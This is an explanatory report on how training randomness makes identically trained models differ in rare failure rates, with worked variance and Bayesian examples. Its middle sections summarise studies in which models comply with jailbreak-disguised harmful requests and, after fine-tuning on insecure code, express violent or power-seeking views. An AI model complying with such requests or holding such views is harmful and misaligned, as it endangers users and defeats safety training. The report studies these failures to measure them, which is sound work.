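Errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97 percent of the runs would get both right, and 21.83 percent did.

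Test-set noise, as Jordan describes it, probably accounts for much of the spread in Coakley and Gundersen's image results. ResNet20 makes more errors than Jordan's classifier did, and his theory suggests that the noise grows with the error rate. If so, 100 equally good ResNet20 models would span about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, compared with the 1.2 points that Coakley and Gundersen found after 200 passes. Test-set noise cannot explain why some of the mine models collapsed.

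Jordan himself found cases where the true accuracy varied. He fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model, 1,000 times to recognise sentences with the same meaning. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset.) The true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times the figure for the smaller BERT-base. He also tested 1,000 ImageNet models on sketches, which were unlike the photographs in their training data. The standard deviation was 0.26 points, more than seven times as high as on photographs, and he could not explain why.

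Later work has found much larger differences on unfamiliar inputs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) accept that variation between seeds may be harmless when the test resembles the training data. They trained small language-model-style networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one much better at the longer sums than the other. The clusters remained when they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error. Ordinary tests may not reveal this kind of failure, since networks with only one layer added numbers of the familiar length with perfect accuracy but could not add the longer ones.

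Jordan's result still holds for well-trained image classifiers on familiar kinds of image, but it concerns only average accuracy, so it doesn't show that models from the same training recipe are equally safe.

### Equal accuracy, unequal failures

Suppose the pharmacy's notes fall into 10,000 equally common kinds, and each training run gets each kind wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The differences on individual kinds average out, so every run has an overall error rate close to 5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points across runs.

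Now suppose that errors are dangerous on only 20 of the kinds. The average run gets one of these wrong, so the mean rate of dangerous failure is one in 10,000 uses. But about 36 percent of runs get none of them wrong and have a rate of zero, while nearly 8 percent get three or more wrong and fail dangerously at three or more times the mean rate. Runs differ this much because 20 kinds are too few for chance errors to average out. Jordan concluded that independent errors leave almost no variation in true accuracy as long as a small number of inputs do not make up most of the distribution. That condition does not hold for dangerous failures when only a few kinds of input can cause them.

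The spread grows if the errors share a cause. For example, all 20 kinds of note might contain a decimal point, and each run might either learn to read decimal points in doses or fail to. Then 95 percent of runs never fail dangerously, and 5 percent do so once in 500 uses. The mean rate is still one in 10,000, and the standard deviation of the overall error rate is still about 0.2 points, so comparing accuracies would not identify the dangerous runs. Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment suggests that such all-or-nothing learning happens, at least in small networks.

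Some direct evidence shows that overall accuracy can vary much less between models than accuracy on a single class. Coakley and Gundersen cite experiments by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single class of image by up to 52.4 percent. These are the largest differences Pham and colleagues saw, so they do not show what is typical.

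### Language models trained more than once

Language models first learn to predict text in pretraining, by far the longest stage of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had shown sudden jumps in training error that a developer would have noticed.

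The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, it was about 0.5. On a four-option test, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions, if both spread their answers evenly. Small models often guess, which lowers agreement, so larger ones may agree more. The study measured accuracy on school-style questions, not harmful failures.

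Tests of safeguards measure failure more directly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how often models comply with harmful requests disguised to get past their safety training. They took models of 1 billion weights that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each dataset. They gave each model the same safety training once with each of two further seeds, which produced 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 requests 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

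Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variance in failure rates between the 150 models to the choice of dataset, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the seed of the safety training. Run-to-run randomness therefore mattered about as much as the choice of dataset. However, the estimates have wide margins, and the pretraining run's share could be anywhere from 16 to 59 percent.

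A single model's failure rate typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the average for its dataset. Test-set noise is unlikely to explain this spread. If each model's results on the 3,212 requests were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, or somewhat more because many of the requests are similar. The mean failure rate was 53 percent according to the judge, or 28 percent after correcting for refusals it missed. On the judge's scale, the run-to-run spread was about a fifteenth of the mean, far smaller than the thousandfold gap in the mixed recipe. But these are common failures under deliberate attack, and rare failures may vary much more, as the example of the 20 kinds of note shows.

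The models differed more in which requests they failed on. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between two models' failure rates across requests, corrected for sampling noise. It was 0.984 for two copies of one pretrained model that had different safety-training seeds. For two models pretrained separately on the same data, it was only 0.811, slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. A developer who finds a model's weak points by attacking it learns a lot about that model, but less about models from other pretraining runs.

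Hardware noise alone made models differ almost as much as changing the seed did. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. The two new models and the original matched each other with an average score of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds on that dataset.

### Misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it with larger models. In some cases the seed affects whether a model acquires an ability. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, reset the last layers to random values and trained the models again on mixes of news and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mix. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights formed two clusters. One cluster scored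 near zero because the models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25 percent or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in all 80 runs. These experiments only approximate repeating the full training, because every run kept most of the same pretrained weights.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two general-purpose datasets, using five seeds for each pair of model and dataset. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled, which gives a failure rate rather than an average of general ability. Every pair became substantially less safe. The seed changed the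 size of the effect but not its direction. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

Chance could account for much of that nine-point gap. Five equally safe models could easily differ by about five points when tested on only 440 requests, and Fraser and colleagues picked the widest gap from several dozen comparisons. Some of those comparisons used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0, which added sampling randomness.

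The seed may also affect whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express violent or power-seeking views on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to reproduce this in 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had a language model rate both copies' answers for alignment from 0 to 10. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The table shows the gap in ratings between the two copies for the five models that showed an effect, with larger numbers meaning worse misalignment.

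| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 200 only |

The size of each gap is more informative than whether it was significant, because significance also depends on how much the ratings scatter. Llama's gap of 0.99 with seed 100 was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base's gap of 1.00 was. The results therefore don't show that three of these models are misaligned with one seed and fine with the other. Llama's gap doubled from seed 100 to seed 200. Seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models. That could be chance, or the seed may have put the training examples in the same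 order for every model, in which case these are not five independent comparisons.

The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved Qwen3-235B at intervals during its 40 steps of fine-tuning. The last version without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who found step 24 safe in one run could not assume it would be safe in another. Two seeds per model are enough to show that runs differ, but not to estimate how often a bad one occurs.

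### What is missing for the largest models

Pretraining a frontier model costs so much that developers rarely do it more than once. Chang and colleagues report that when Madaan and colleagues pretrained a model of 7 billion weights ten times, each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU. Van der Wal and colleagues repeated pretraining only for models of up to 410 million weights because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. Even repeated fine-tuning can be impractical. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on making language models safe without making them unhelpful, reports that retraining every model from several seeds was not feasible. Its researchers instead sampled five answers per prompt from one trained model, which measures only sampling randomness, and they acknowledge that this does not replace retraining.

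Researchers therefore have to infer a frontier model's run-to-run spread from small models or from fine-tuning. Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent effect of model size on the spread, so there is no simple rule for scaling up from small models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen model learned the format in every run at a setting where the smaller one often failed, but when it had fewer questions to learn from, it too succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A frontier model may likewise be reliable at tasks that small models learn in only some runs, and still vary from run to run at harder ones. Some failures are also rare in small models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds, so repeated runs of a model with 1 billion weights might have shown no spread.

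Fine-tuning experiments hold the pretrained model fixed, so they miss variation between pretraining runs. In Chang and colleagues' data, randomness accounted for 51 percent of the variance, and the seed of the safety training accounted for 19 of those 51 percentage points. A study that repeated only the safety training would have found about 37 percent of the run-to-run variance, or a standard deviation about 60 percent of the true one. This ratio may differ for other behaviour. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT models in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the answers to language tasks more than a new pretraining seed did.

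Rare failures are even harder to compare. None of these studies measured a failure as rare as one in 100,000 uses, the rate of the good model in the mixed recipe. A tester would need a million uses of each model to see about ten failures at that rate, or ten million uses in total to compare ten models from the same recipe.

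## How can an experiment separate training, input and sampling randomness?

When two sister runs score differently on a test, the difference may come from their weights, the notes each one happened to receive, or the tokens the software sampled. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary each one while holding the other two fixed.

### The crossed design

The pharmacy's developer could train several models from one recipe, changing only the seed. Every model gets the same notes, drawn at random from the operating profile, and answers each note several times, sampling new tokens each time. A pharmacist marks each answer 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this design *crossed* because it combines every run with every input.

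| What the developer repeats | What stays fixed | What the repeats reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Weights and note | Sampling randomness |
| Notes | Weights | How the chance of failure varies from note to note |
| Training runs | Recipe and notes | Run-to-run spread |
| Runs, notes and outputs together | Recipe | Whether different runs fail on different notes |

Only repeated training runs can show how much the failure rate varies between runs. If a developer has one model that failed 10 times in 10,000 uses, a million more uses would give a more precise estimate of its failure rate θ, but would not show how much θ differs in other runs of the same training process. The usual estimate of the variance between runs divides the sum of squared deviations from the average by the number of runs minus one, which for a single run is zero divided by zero. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky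 and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, and they note that a single model is not enough to estimate the variance due to the pretraining seed.

### Splitting the variance of one outcome

Let Y be 1 if a use fails and 0 if it does not. Draw a run at random from the run population, then an input, then an output. The probability of failure is μ = E[θ(W)], and the variance of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is its mean times one minus its mean, here μ(1 − μ). For one particular run, the variance is θ(1 − θ) by the same rule. The law of total variance then gives the overall variance as the average variance within runs plus the variance of the runs' means:

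Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

Multiplying out confirms this. The right-hand side is E[θ] − E[θ²] + E[θ²] − μ², which reduces to μ − μ².

The first term covers everything that changes from one use of a model to the next. Write q(w, x) for the probability that run w fails on input x, which is the earlier q(x) with the run made explicit. Applying the law again within one run gives

θ(1 − θ) = Var[q(w, x)] + E[q(w, x) · (1 − q(w, x))],

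where both the variance and the mean are over inputs. The first part comes from the inputs and the second from sampling.

The pharmacy's model from the first example fails with probability 0.018 on 2 percent of its notes and never on the rest. The input part of its variance is about 0.000006 and the sampling part is about 0.00035, so sampling accounts for 98 percent of the total. The sister run that failed on the same notes with probability 0.73 has an input part of 0.0104 and a sampling part of 0.0039, so sampling accounts for only 27 percent, even though both models run at the same temperature. A developer therefore can't assume that the split measured on one model holds for the next.

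The variances of these parts add up, but their standard deviations and interval widths do not. Gruber and colleagues point out that even in simple linear regression, the total uncertainty of a prediction interval is not the sum of an aleatoric part and a part due to estimation.

### When runs fail on different inputs

Suppose a training recipe produces two kinds of model equally often. One kind always misreads notes with a decimal point, and the other always misreads notes with an abbreviated drug name. Each type of note makes up 1 percent of the total, and no note has both features. Every run has the same error rate, θ = 0.01, so Var(θ) is zero, but which patients get the wrong dose depends on the run. Statisticians call this a *run-by-input interaction*.

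To measure it, average q(w, x) over the runs to get s(x), the chance that a randomly chosen run fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee used the same quantity for programs. The input part, averaged over runs, then splits once more:

average input part = Var[s(x)] + interaction.

In this example, each run's input part is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Because s(x) is 0.5 on 2 percent of the notes and 0 on the others, its variance is 0.0049, which leaves 0.0050 for the interaction. Someone who tested only one run would attribute the whole 0.0099 to some notes being harder than others, although about half of it is disagreement between runs.

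Measuring the interaction requires at least two outputs for each pair of run and note. With only one output per pair, two runs could disagree because their probabilities differ or only because different tokens were sampled. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) fits a crossed model to the scores that language models from several providers gave to the same texts, with terms for text and provider and a residual for everything else. That residual combines the interaction between text and provider with any randomness in the scoring.

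An interaction can also look like run-to-run spread, because it produces test-set noise. Jordan derived a correction for runs that share a test set of n inputs. His unbiased estimate of Var(θ) is

n/(n − 1) × [variance of the runs' scores − (1/n²) × sum of the variances on each input],

where the variance on an input is the variance between runs of the result on that input alone. This correction produced his small estimate for fully trained image classifiers. After only four passes through the data, by contrast, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, and independent errors on each image would by themselves have produced 0.22. Subtracting the squares leaves 0.52, so the briefly trained networks really did differ in quality.

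### Five runs, one of them bad

Suppose the developer trains five sister runs and tests each on its own 10,000 independent uses. They fail 8, 12, 9, 11 and 110 times, so the failure shares are 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0009, 0.0011 and 0.0110, with a mean of 0.0030 and a variance of 0.0000200.

Some of that variance would appear even if all five runs had the same θ, because each share comes from a limited number of uses. For a run with failure share f over m uses, an unbiased estimate of this noise is f(1 − f)/(m − 1). It averages 0.0000003 over the five runs. The estimated variance between runs is therefore

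0.0000200 − 0.0000003 = 0.0000197,

and its square root, the run-to-run standard deviation, is about 0.0044. That is larger than the mean failure share.

The fifth run supplies nearly all of the estimated variance between runs. Without it, the variance of the shares is 0.00000003, which is less than the noise estimate of 0.0000001. The difference is negative, which analysts usually report as zero, so the other four runs alone would make the training recipe look perfectly consistent.

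The figure of 0.0044 is much less reliable than 50,000 uses might suggest. Those uses measure each run's failure rate fairly well, but the spread between runs is estimated from only five runs. Even if failure rates were normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would extend from about 0.0027 to 0.013, and one run at ten times the rate of the others fits a normal distribution poorly. With the mixed recipe from the running example, where one run in ten is bad, a developer who trained five models would see no bad run 59 percent of the time.

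The calculation would change slightly if all five runs had received the same 10,000 notes. An unusually hard set of notes would raise every run's share without increasing the differences between runs, so subtracting f(1 − f)/(m − 1) would remove too much, and Jordan's correction would be the right one. The choice hardly matters here because the noise is under 2 percent of the variance.

### Why a tiny share of one outcome can dominate a count

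For the mixed recipe, Var(θ) is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.00001)², or about 0.00000898. The variance of a single outcome is 0.001009 × (1 − 0.001009), or about 0.001008. Training randomness therefore explains only 0.9 percent of the variance of one outcome, so an analyst might understandably leave it out.

The ratio of these two variances is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is the correlation between the results of two uses of the same model, when that model is drawn at random from the run population. For the mixed recipe, ρ is small (0.0089) because most uses succeed whichever model is in service.

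A count adds up many outcomes, and each pair of them contributes a covariance of Var(θ). Over m uses there are m variances but m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of the number of failures is

m · μ(1 − μ) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 uses, the bracketed term is 1 + 999 × 0.0089, or about 9.9. If each use came from a newly trained model, the number of failures would have a mean of 1.009 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. With one model throughout, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 3.2. In 90 percent of cases the pharmacy has a good model, which fails an average of 0.01 times per thousand uses, and in the other 10 percent it has a bad one, which fails an average of ten times.

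The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn about the recipe's mean failure rate. An average over R runs retains an error variance of Var(θ)/R no matter how many notes each run receives. For five runs of the mixed recipe, this gives a standard error of 0.0013, which is more than the mean itself. Only further training runs would reduce it. (For the rate of the deployed model, by contrast, further tests of that model are enough.)

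### How evaluation papers divide the noise

Researchers who test language models have worked out much of this for inputs and outputs, usually with the model held fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population. In the notation used here, a test with n questions and K answers to each has an average score with variance

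(Var[q(x)] + E[q(x) · (1 − q(x))]/K) / n.

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the sampling part of the variance. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the input part is 1/12 and the sampling part is 1/6. Taking four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

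Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling randomness. If each answer in his example is a single true-or-false token, then at temperature zero the model always gets a question right if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The sampling variance disappears, but the input variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variance came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, with similar totals.

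Wang calls the two components data noise and prediction noise, and measures them for pairs of models on the same questions. Prediction noise was typically larger. But these tests all score whether answers are correct, so the finding may not carry over to rare, harmful failures.

Wang lists the training seed among the sources of prediction noise, next to the draw of tokens, but adds in an appendix that the two behave differently. The variance of an average score equals the average variance per question divided by the number of questions only if the seed acts independently on each question. Wang notes that prediction seeds meet this condition but training seeds do not. Applying the formula to training seeds would give the variance for a service that trains a new model for every question. For the mixed recipe over 1,000 uses, this mistake makes the variance 9.9 times too small.

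This difference also affects how efficiently each kind of noise can be measured. One can estimate prediction noise by running a whole test five times and taking the variance of the five scores, or by averaging the variance on each question. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second, because it uses five numbers where the second uses 500. The second method can't be used for training seeds because each seed affects every question at once, so five runs give only five observations of θ however long the test is.

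Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, to see whether their scores differed by more than ordinary noise would explain. On a test labelled "nq", more pairs differed significantly than would be expected by chance, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fewer did. So models trained with different seeds can look interchangeable on one test but not on another.

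Sellam and colleagues treat training as a separate source of randomness. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, randomly draws a new set of runs from the 25 they trained, with repeats allowed, and separately draws test examples in the same way. It then recalculates the average score, and repeating this many times shows how uncertain that average is. They used it to compare two ways of weakening BERT's association of occupations with gender, one that retrained the model from scratch and one that only continued its training. Retraining appeared to do better, but with a p-value of 0.13 the difference could easily have been chance. The p-value fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and treated the 60 occupations in the test as fixed, and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source made weak evidence look stronger.

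Language models now mark many of these tests, which adds another source of variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had such judges score the same answers repeatedly and found that 44.7 percent of the variance in scores lay within questions and so came from the judge's own randomness. Repetition averages that out, but it does not remove a judge's consistent tendency to be strict or lenient. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94 percent of the variance on one benchmark to such differences between judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise separates variation that shrinks as a tester collects more items, prompts or repetitions from the effect of the scoring method, which shrinks only if the tester averages over several methods. In a comparison of sister runs, the same judge or panel of judges should therefore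 score every run, though a shared bias could still distort the estimate of θ for all of them.

### Seeds compared with training data

A training recipe holds the data fixed, so the experiments above leave out chance in which examples the developer collected. Jain and Bates compared this source of randomness with the seed. For each of four classification tasks, they made several randomly reweighted copies of the training data and trained several networks on each copy, changing only the seed. They used ten copies and ten seeds for three of the tasks, and four of each for ImageNet, the largest.

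They then split the disagreement between predictions into a part due to seeds and a part due to reweighting. The reweighting part was 0.21 times the size of the seed part for the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.42 times for news articles, 0.50 times for ImageNet and 0.55 times for pictures of skin lesions.

The true ratios may be lower still. Seed noise does not fully average out over ten seeds, so the averages would differ a little from one copy of the data to the next even if reweighting had no effect. When the disagreements are small, this noise adds about 0.1 to the ratio with ten seeds and about 0.25 with four. Jain and Bates describe estimating the components with plain averages. If they did not correct for this noise, it accounts for about half of the ImageNet figure, which would strengthen their conclusion that the seed matters more.

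Their measure counts any disagreement about any input, so the recipe whose models misread either decimal points or abbreviations would have a large seed component even though its failure rate would not vary between runs.

### Mistakes that distort the estimates

Rounding can change a model's output even at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations commonly assume it does not, and a developer who makes the same assumption may treat the sampling part as zero and collect only one output per note. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 server set-ups. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about nine percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit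 format. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it was only about one point with 16 bits.

Rounding has more chances to change the output of reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in these models are often nearly tied. If a developer tests one sister run on two GPUs and the next on four, the rounding differences will look like differences between the training runs, so every run needs the same serving set-up.

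Repeating a note on a quiet test server may not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic can be repeatable for any given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes, and still vary between batches. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports sending one prompt to a model with 8 billion weights, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. The output changed at the 58th token in a batch of eight identical prompts but matched the original throughout in the larger batches, so a tester who tried only a batch of 32 would have concluded that the model was deterministic. One prompt can't establish how often this happens, but it is enough reason to repeat notes under traffic like that of the real service.

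Counting repeated answers as independent uses causes a different error. Suppose the developer tests each run on 500 notes, with 20 answers to each, and records this as 10,000 uses. If a run either always fails or never fails on a given note, the 20 answers contain no more information than one. If five runs all have θ = 0.003 and each is tested on its own sample of notes, the choice of notes alone will give their failure shares a standard deviation of about 0.0024. An analyst who sets m to 10,000 in the formula will subtract only a twentieth of the variance from the choice of notes and report, on average, a run-to-run spread of about 0.0024, even though the runs have the same failure rate.

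Miller warns against pooling answers in this way and recommends averaging the answers to each question first. Related questions, such as several about one passage or translations of one problem, should also be treated as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for such groups made the standard error about three times as large. For the pharmacy, the group might be a ward, a doctor or a patient.

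The last mistake is to vary the seed only in fine-tuning. For a model that goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning, the law of total variance gives

Var(θ) = variance between pretrained models + average variance between fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model.

An experiment that starts every run from the same pretrained model can estimate only the second term, and only for that model. Two of Jain and Bates's four tasks have this limit. Their skin-lesion classifiers all use features from one pretrained network, and their news classifiers all start from one small language model, so the seed component for these tasks covers only the final stage of training.

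An experiment that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning needs several fine-tuning runs for each of several pretraining runs. For their gender-bias study, Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each of their 25 pretrained models. The resulting 125 classifiers came from only 25 independent pretraining runs, so the Multi-Bootstrap averages the five results for each pretrained model before comparing one pretrained model with another.

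## How should the failure-rate distribution of a deployed model be set?

An experiment with sister runs describes what a recipe tends to produce. A pharmacy that has installed one model needs a distribution for that model's own failure rate, θ. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. Test sister runs, and use the results to describe how θ varies over the run population.
2. Take that distribution as the *prior* for the deployed model, which is what someone should believe about θ before testing it.
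3. Test the deployed model and update the prior on those tests alone. The result is the *posterior*.

The sister runs' test results should affect the deployed model's failure-rate distribution only through the prior. In the earlier example, five sister runs failed 150 times in 50,000 uses. Someone who treated these as tests of the deployed model would report a failure rate of 0.0030 with a narrow margin, even though none of the five runs had a rate near 0.0030. If the deployed model was one of the runs in the experiment, the developer should leave its results out of the first step so that they aren't counted twice.

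The first step also requires checking the sister runs' answers against the correct ones. Counting how often the runs disagree takes less work, but it misses errors that they all make. For example, if every run of a recipe misreads the same abbreviation, the runs agree but patients get the wrong dose. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty miss important parts of it, mainly because they neglect model bias.

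### How nuclear analysts estimate the rate at one plant

Nuclear risk analysts have used this procedure for decades. A cooling pump may run for years without failing, so one plant's records provide little evidence about its failure rate, but about a hundred other plants have similar pumps. Kaplan and Garrick's population variability curve describes how the rate differs between plants. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) explains how to estimate such a curve from the records of many plants and use it as the prior for one plant's rate.

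The usual version assumes that plant i has a constant failure rate λ(i), drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive numbers) with parameters α and β. If the pump at that plant then fails x times in t hours, the best estimate of its rate is

(α + x) / (β + t).

The prior therefore counts as β hours of experience with α failures. A plant's estimate starts near the population average and moves toward the plant's own observed failure rate as its record grows. For equipment that fails when called on instead of after so many hours, analysts use an equivalent model for the probability of failure per demand. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Analysis of Data Related to Ageing of Nuclear Power Plant* (Rodionov, Kelly and Klügel, 2009) also covers this model. An AI model's θ is a probability of failure per demand.

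In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) checked how well population priors predict real failures. For five types of component in the US regulator's database, they estimated each plant's failure rate from 1998 to 2000 data and compared the estimates with the plant's record from 2001 to 2015. The best population methods had errors up to about half as large as those of estimates from each plant's record alone. Priors meant to express no information did worst.

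The improvement was an average over plants. For motor-driven pumps, the team's main population method gave a worse estimate than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants. Over all five components, it was worse in 75 of 218 cases. The loss of accuracy was greatest at plants with an unusually high failure rate, because the prior pulls their estimates down towards those of the other plants. Gribok and colleagues conclude that population priors are the way to improve accuracy across an industry, but that someone interested in one particular plant should consider other methods too.

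A pharmacy uses one particular model and worries that it came from an unusually bad training run, so the prior should include bad runs as a real possibility. The pharmacy should still use the prior, because nobody knows in advance whether their own model is atypical, and an untested model has no record to use instead.

### The running example after 500 clean tests

For the mixed recipe, the prior is a 10 percent chance of a bad model (θ = 0.01) and a 90 percent chance of a good one (θ = 0.00001). Suppose the pharmacy runs 500 notes from its usual mix through the model and finds no failures. A bad model would pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066, and a good one with probability 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.995. The probability that the model is bad is now

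0.1 × 0.0066 / (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07 percent. The mean failure rate falls from about 1 in 1,000 to

0.00073 × 0.01 + 0.99927 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.000017,

or 1.7 in 100,000. Every further 230 clean tests would cut the odds of a bad model by another factor of ten.

A single failure would greatly change the probability that the model is bad. If 499 notes had passed and one had failed, that probability would be about 43 percent.

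Suppose the developer then retrains from the same recipe and replaces the weights. The 500 tests were run on the old model, so the new one has a 10 percent chance of being bad, and the mean failure rate is back at about 1 in 1,000 until somebody tests it.

The return to exactly 10 percent depends on knowing the recipe's true share of bad runs, which a real developer has to estimate. If the developer starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then tests five sister runs and finds them all good, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14 percent, that the next run is bad. If long testing shows that the next run is also good, the probability for the one after it is 1/8. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical* model because it has one layer of uncertainty about θ and another about the population from which θ comes. In this model, tests of the old weights carry over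 only weakly to a retrained model, as one more example of what the recipe produces.

### A smooth prior

Few recipes produce just two kinds of model. When failure rates vary continuously, the beta distribution is a convenient prior. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). After r failures in n tests, the posterior is another beta distribution with parameters a + r and b + n − r, so its mean is

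(a + r) / (a + b + n).

As with the pumps, a Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b earlier tests, of which a failed. A Beta(0.5, 499.5) prior has a mean of 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the posterior is Beta(0.5, 3499.5), with a mean of 0.5/3,500, or 1 in 7,000.

The sum a + b depends on how much the runs differ. For a beta distribution, it equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If a recipe's runs are nearly identical, ρ is tiny and a + b is huge, so a few thousand tests of one model barely change the estimate. Clean tests lower the estimate most when runs differ widely, because they then rule out many bad models the recipe might have produced.

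### Same mean, different answers

Priors with the same mean failure rate can lead to different estimates after testing. The four priors below all have a mean of about 1 in 1,000. The second has the same mean and variance as the mixed recipe.

| Prior for θ | Mean failures per 100,000 uses, untested | After 500 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed recipe: 10% bad, 90% good | 101 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
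| Beta(0.11, 111) | 101 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Beta(0.5, 499.5) | 100 | 50 | 14 |
| Every run has θ = 0.001009 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

After 500 clean tests, the first two answers differ by a factor of ten, even though an experiment that reported only the mean and variance of θ could not distinguish their priors. The mixed recipe produces no models with failure rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, so a model that passes 500 tests is almost certainly good. The beta prior allows for models with intermediate rates, such as 0.001, which would usually pass.

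Data from sister runs may not settle the shape of the failure-rate distribution. The five runs that failed 8, 12, 9, 11 and 110 times in 10,000 uses had a mean rate of 0.0030 and a between-run variance of 0.0000197. A beta distribution with that mean and variance is Beta(0.45, 150). Suppose the developer deploys a sixth run, which passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The beta prior then gives a mean of 14 failures per 100,000 uses. Another developer might give each of the five measured rates a probability of one fifth, and would get a mean of 93. This five-point prior excludes rates below 0.0008, the lowest rate measured. The beta prior assumes that about a third of all runs have rates below 0.0005, although no run in the experiment did.

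Neither prior is obviously right. A developer should calculate the answer under several priors that fit the sister runs about equally well, and report the range. Finding out why the fifth run failed so often may help more than any choice of prior. If that run didn't learn something the others did, the developer can write test notes for it.

### Nested simulation

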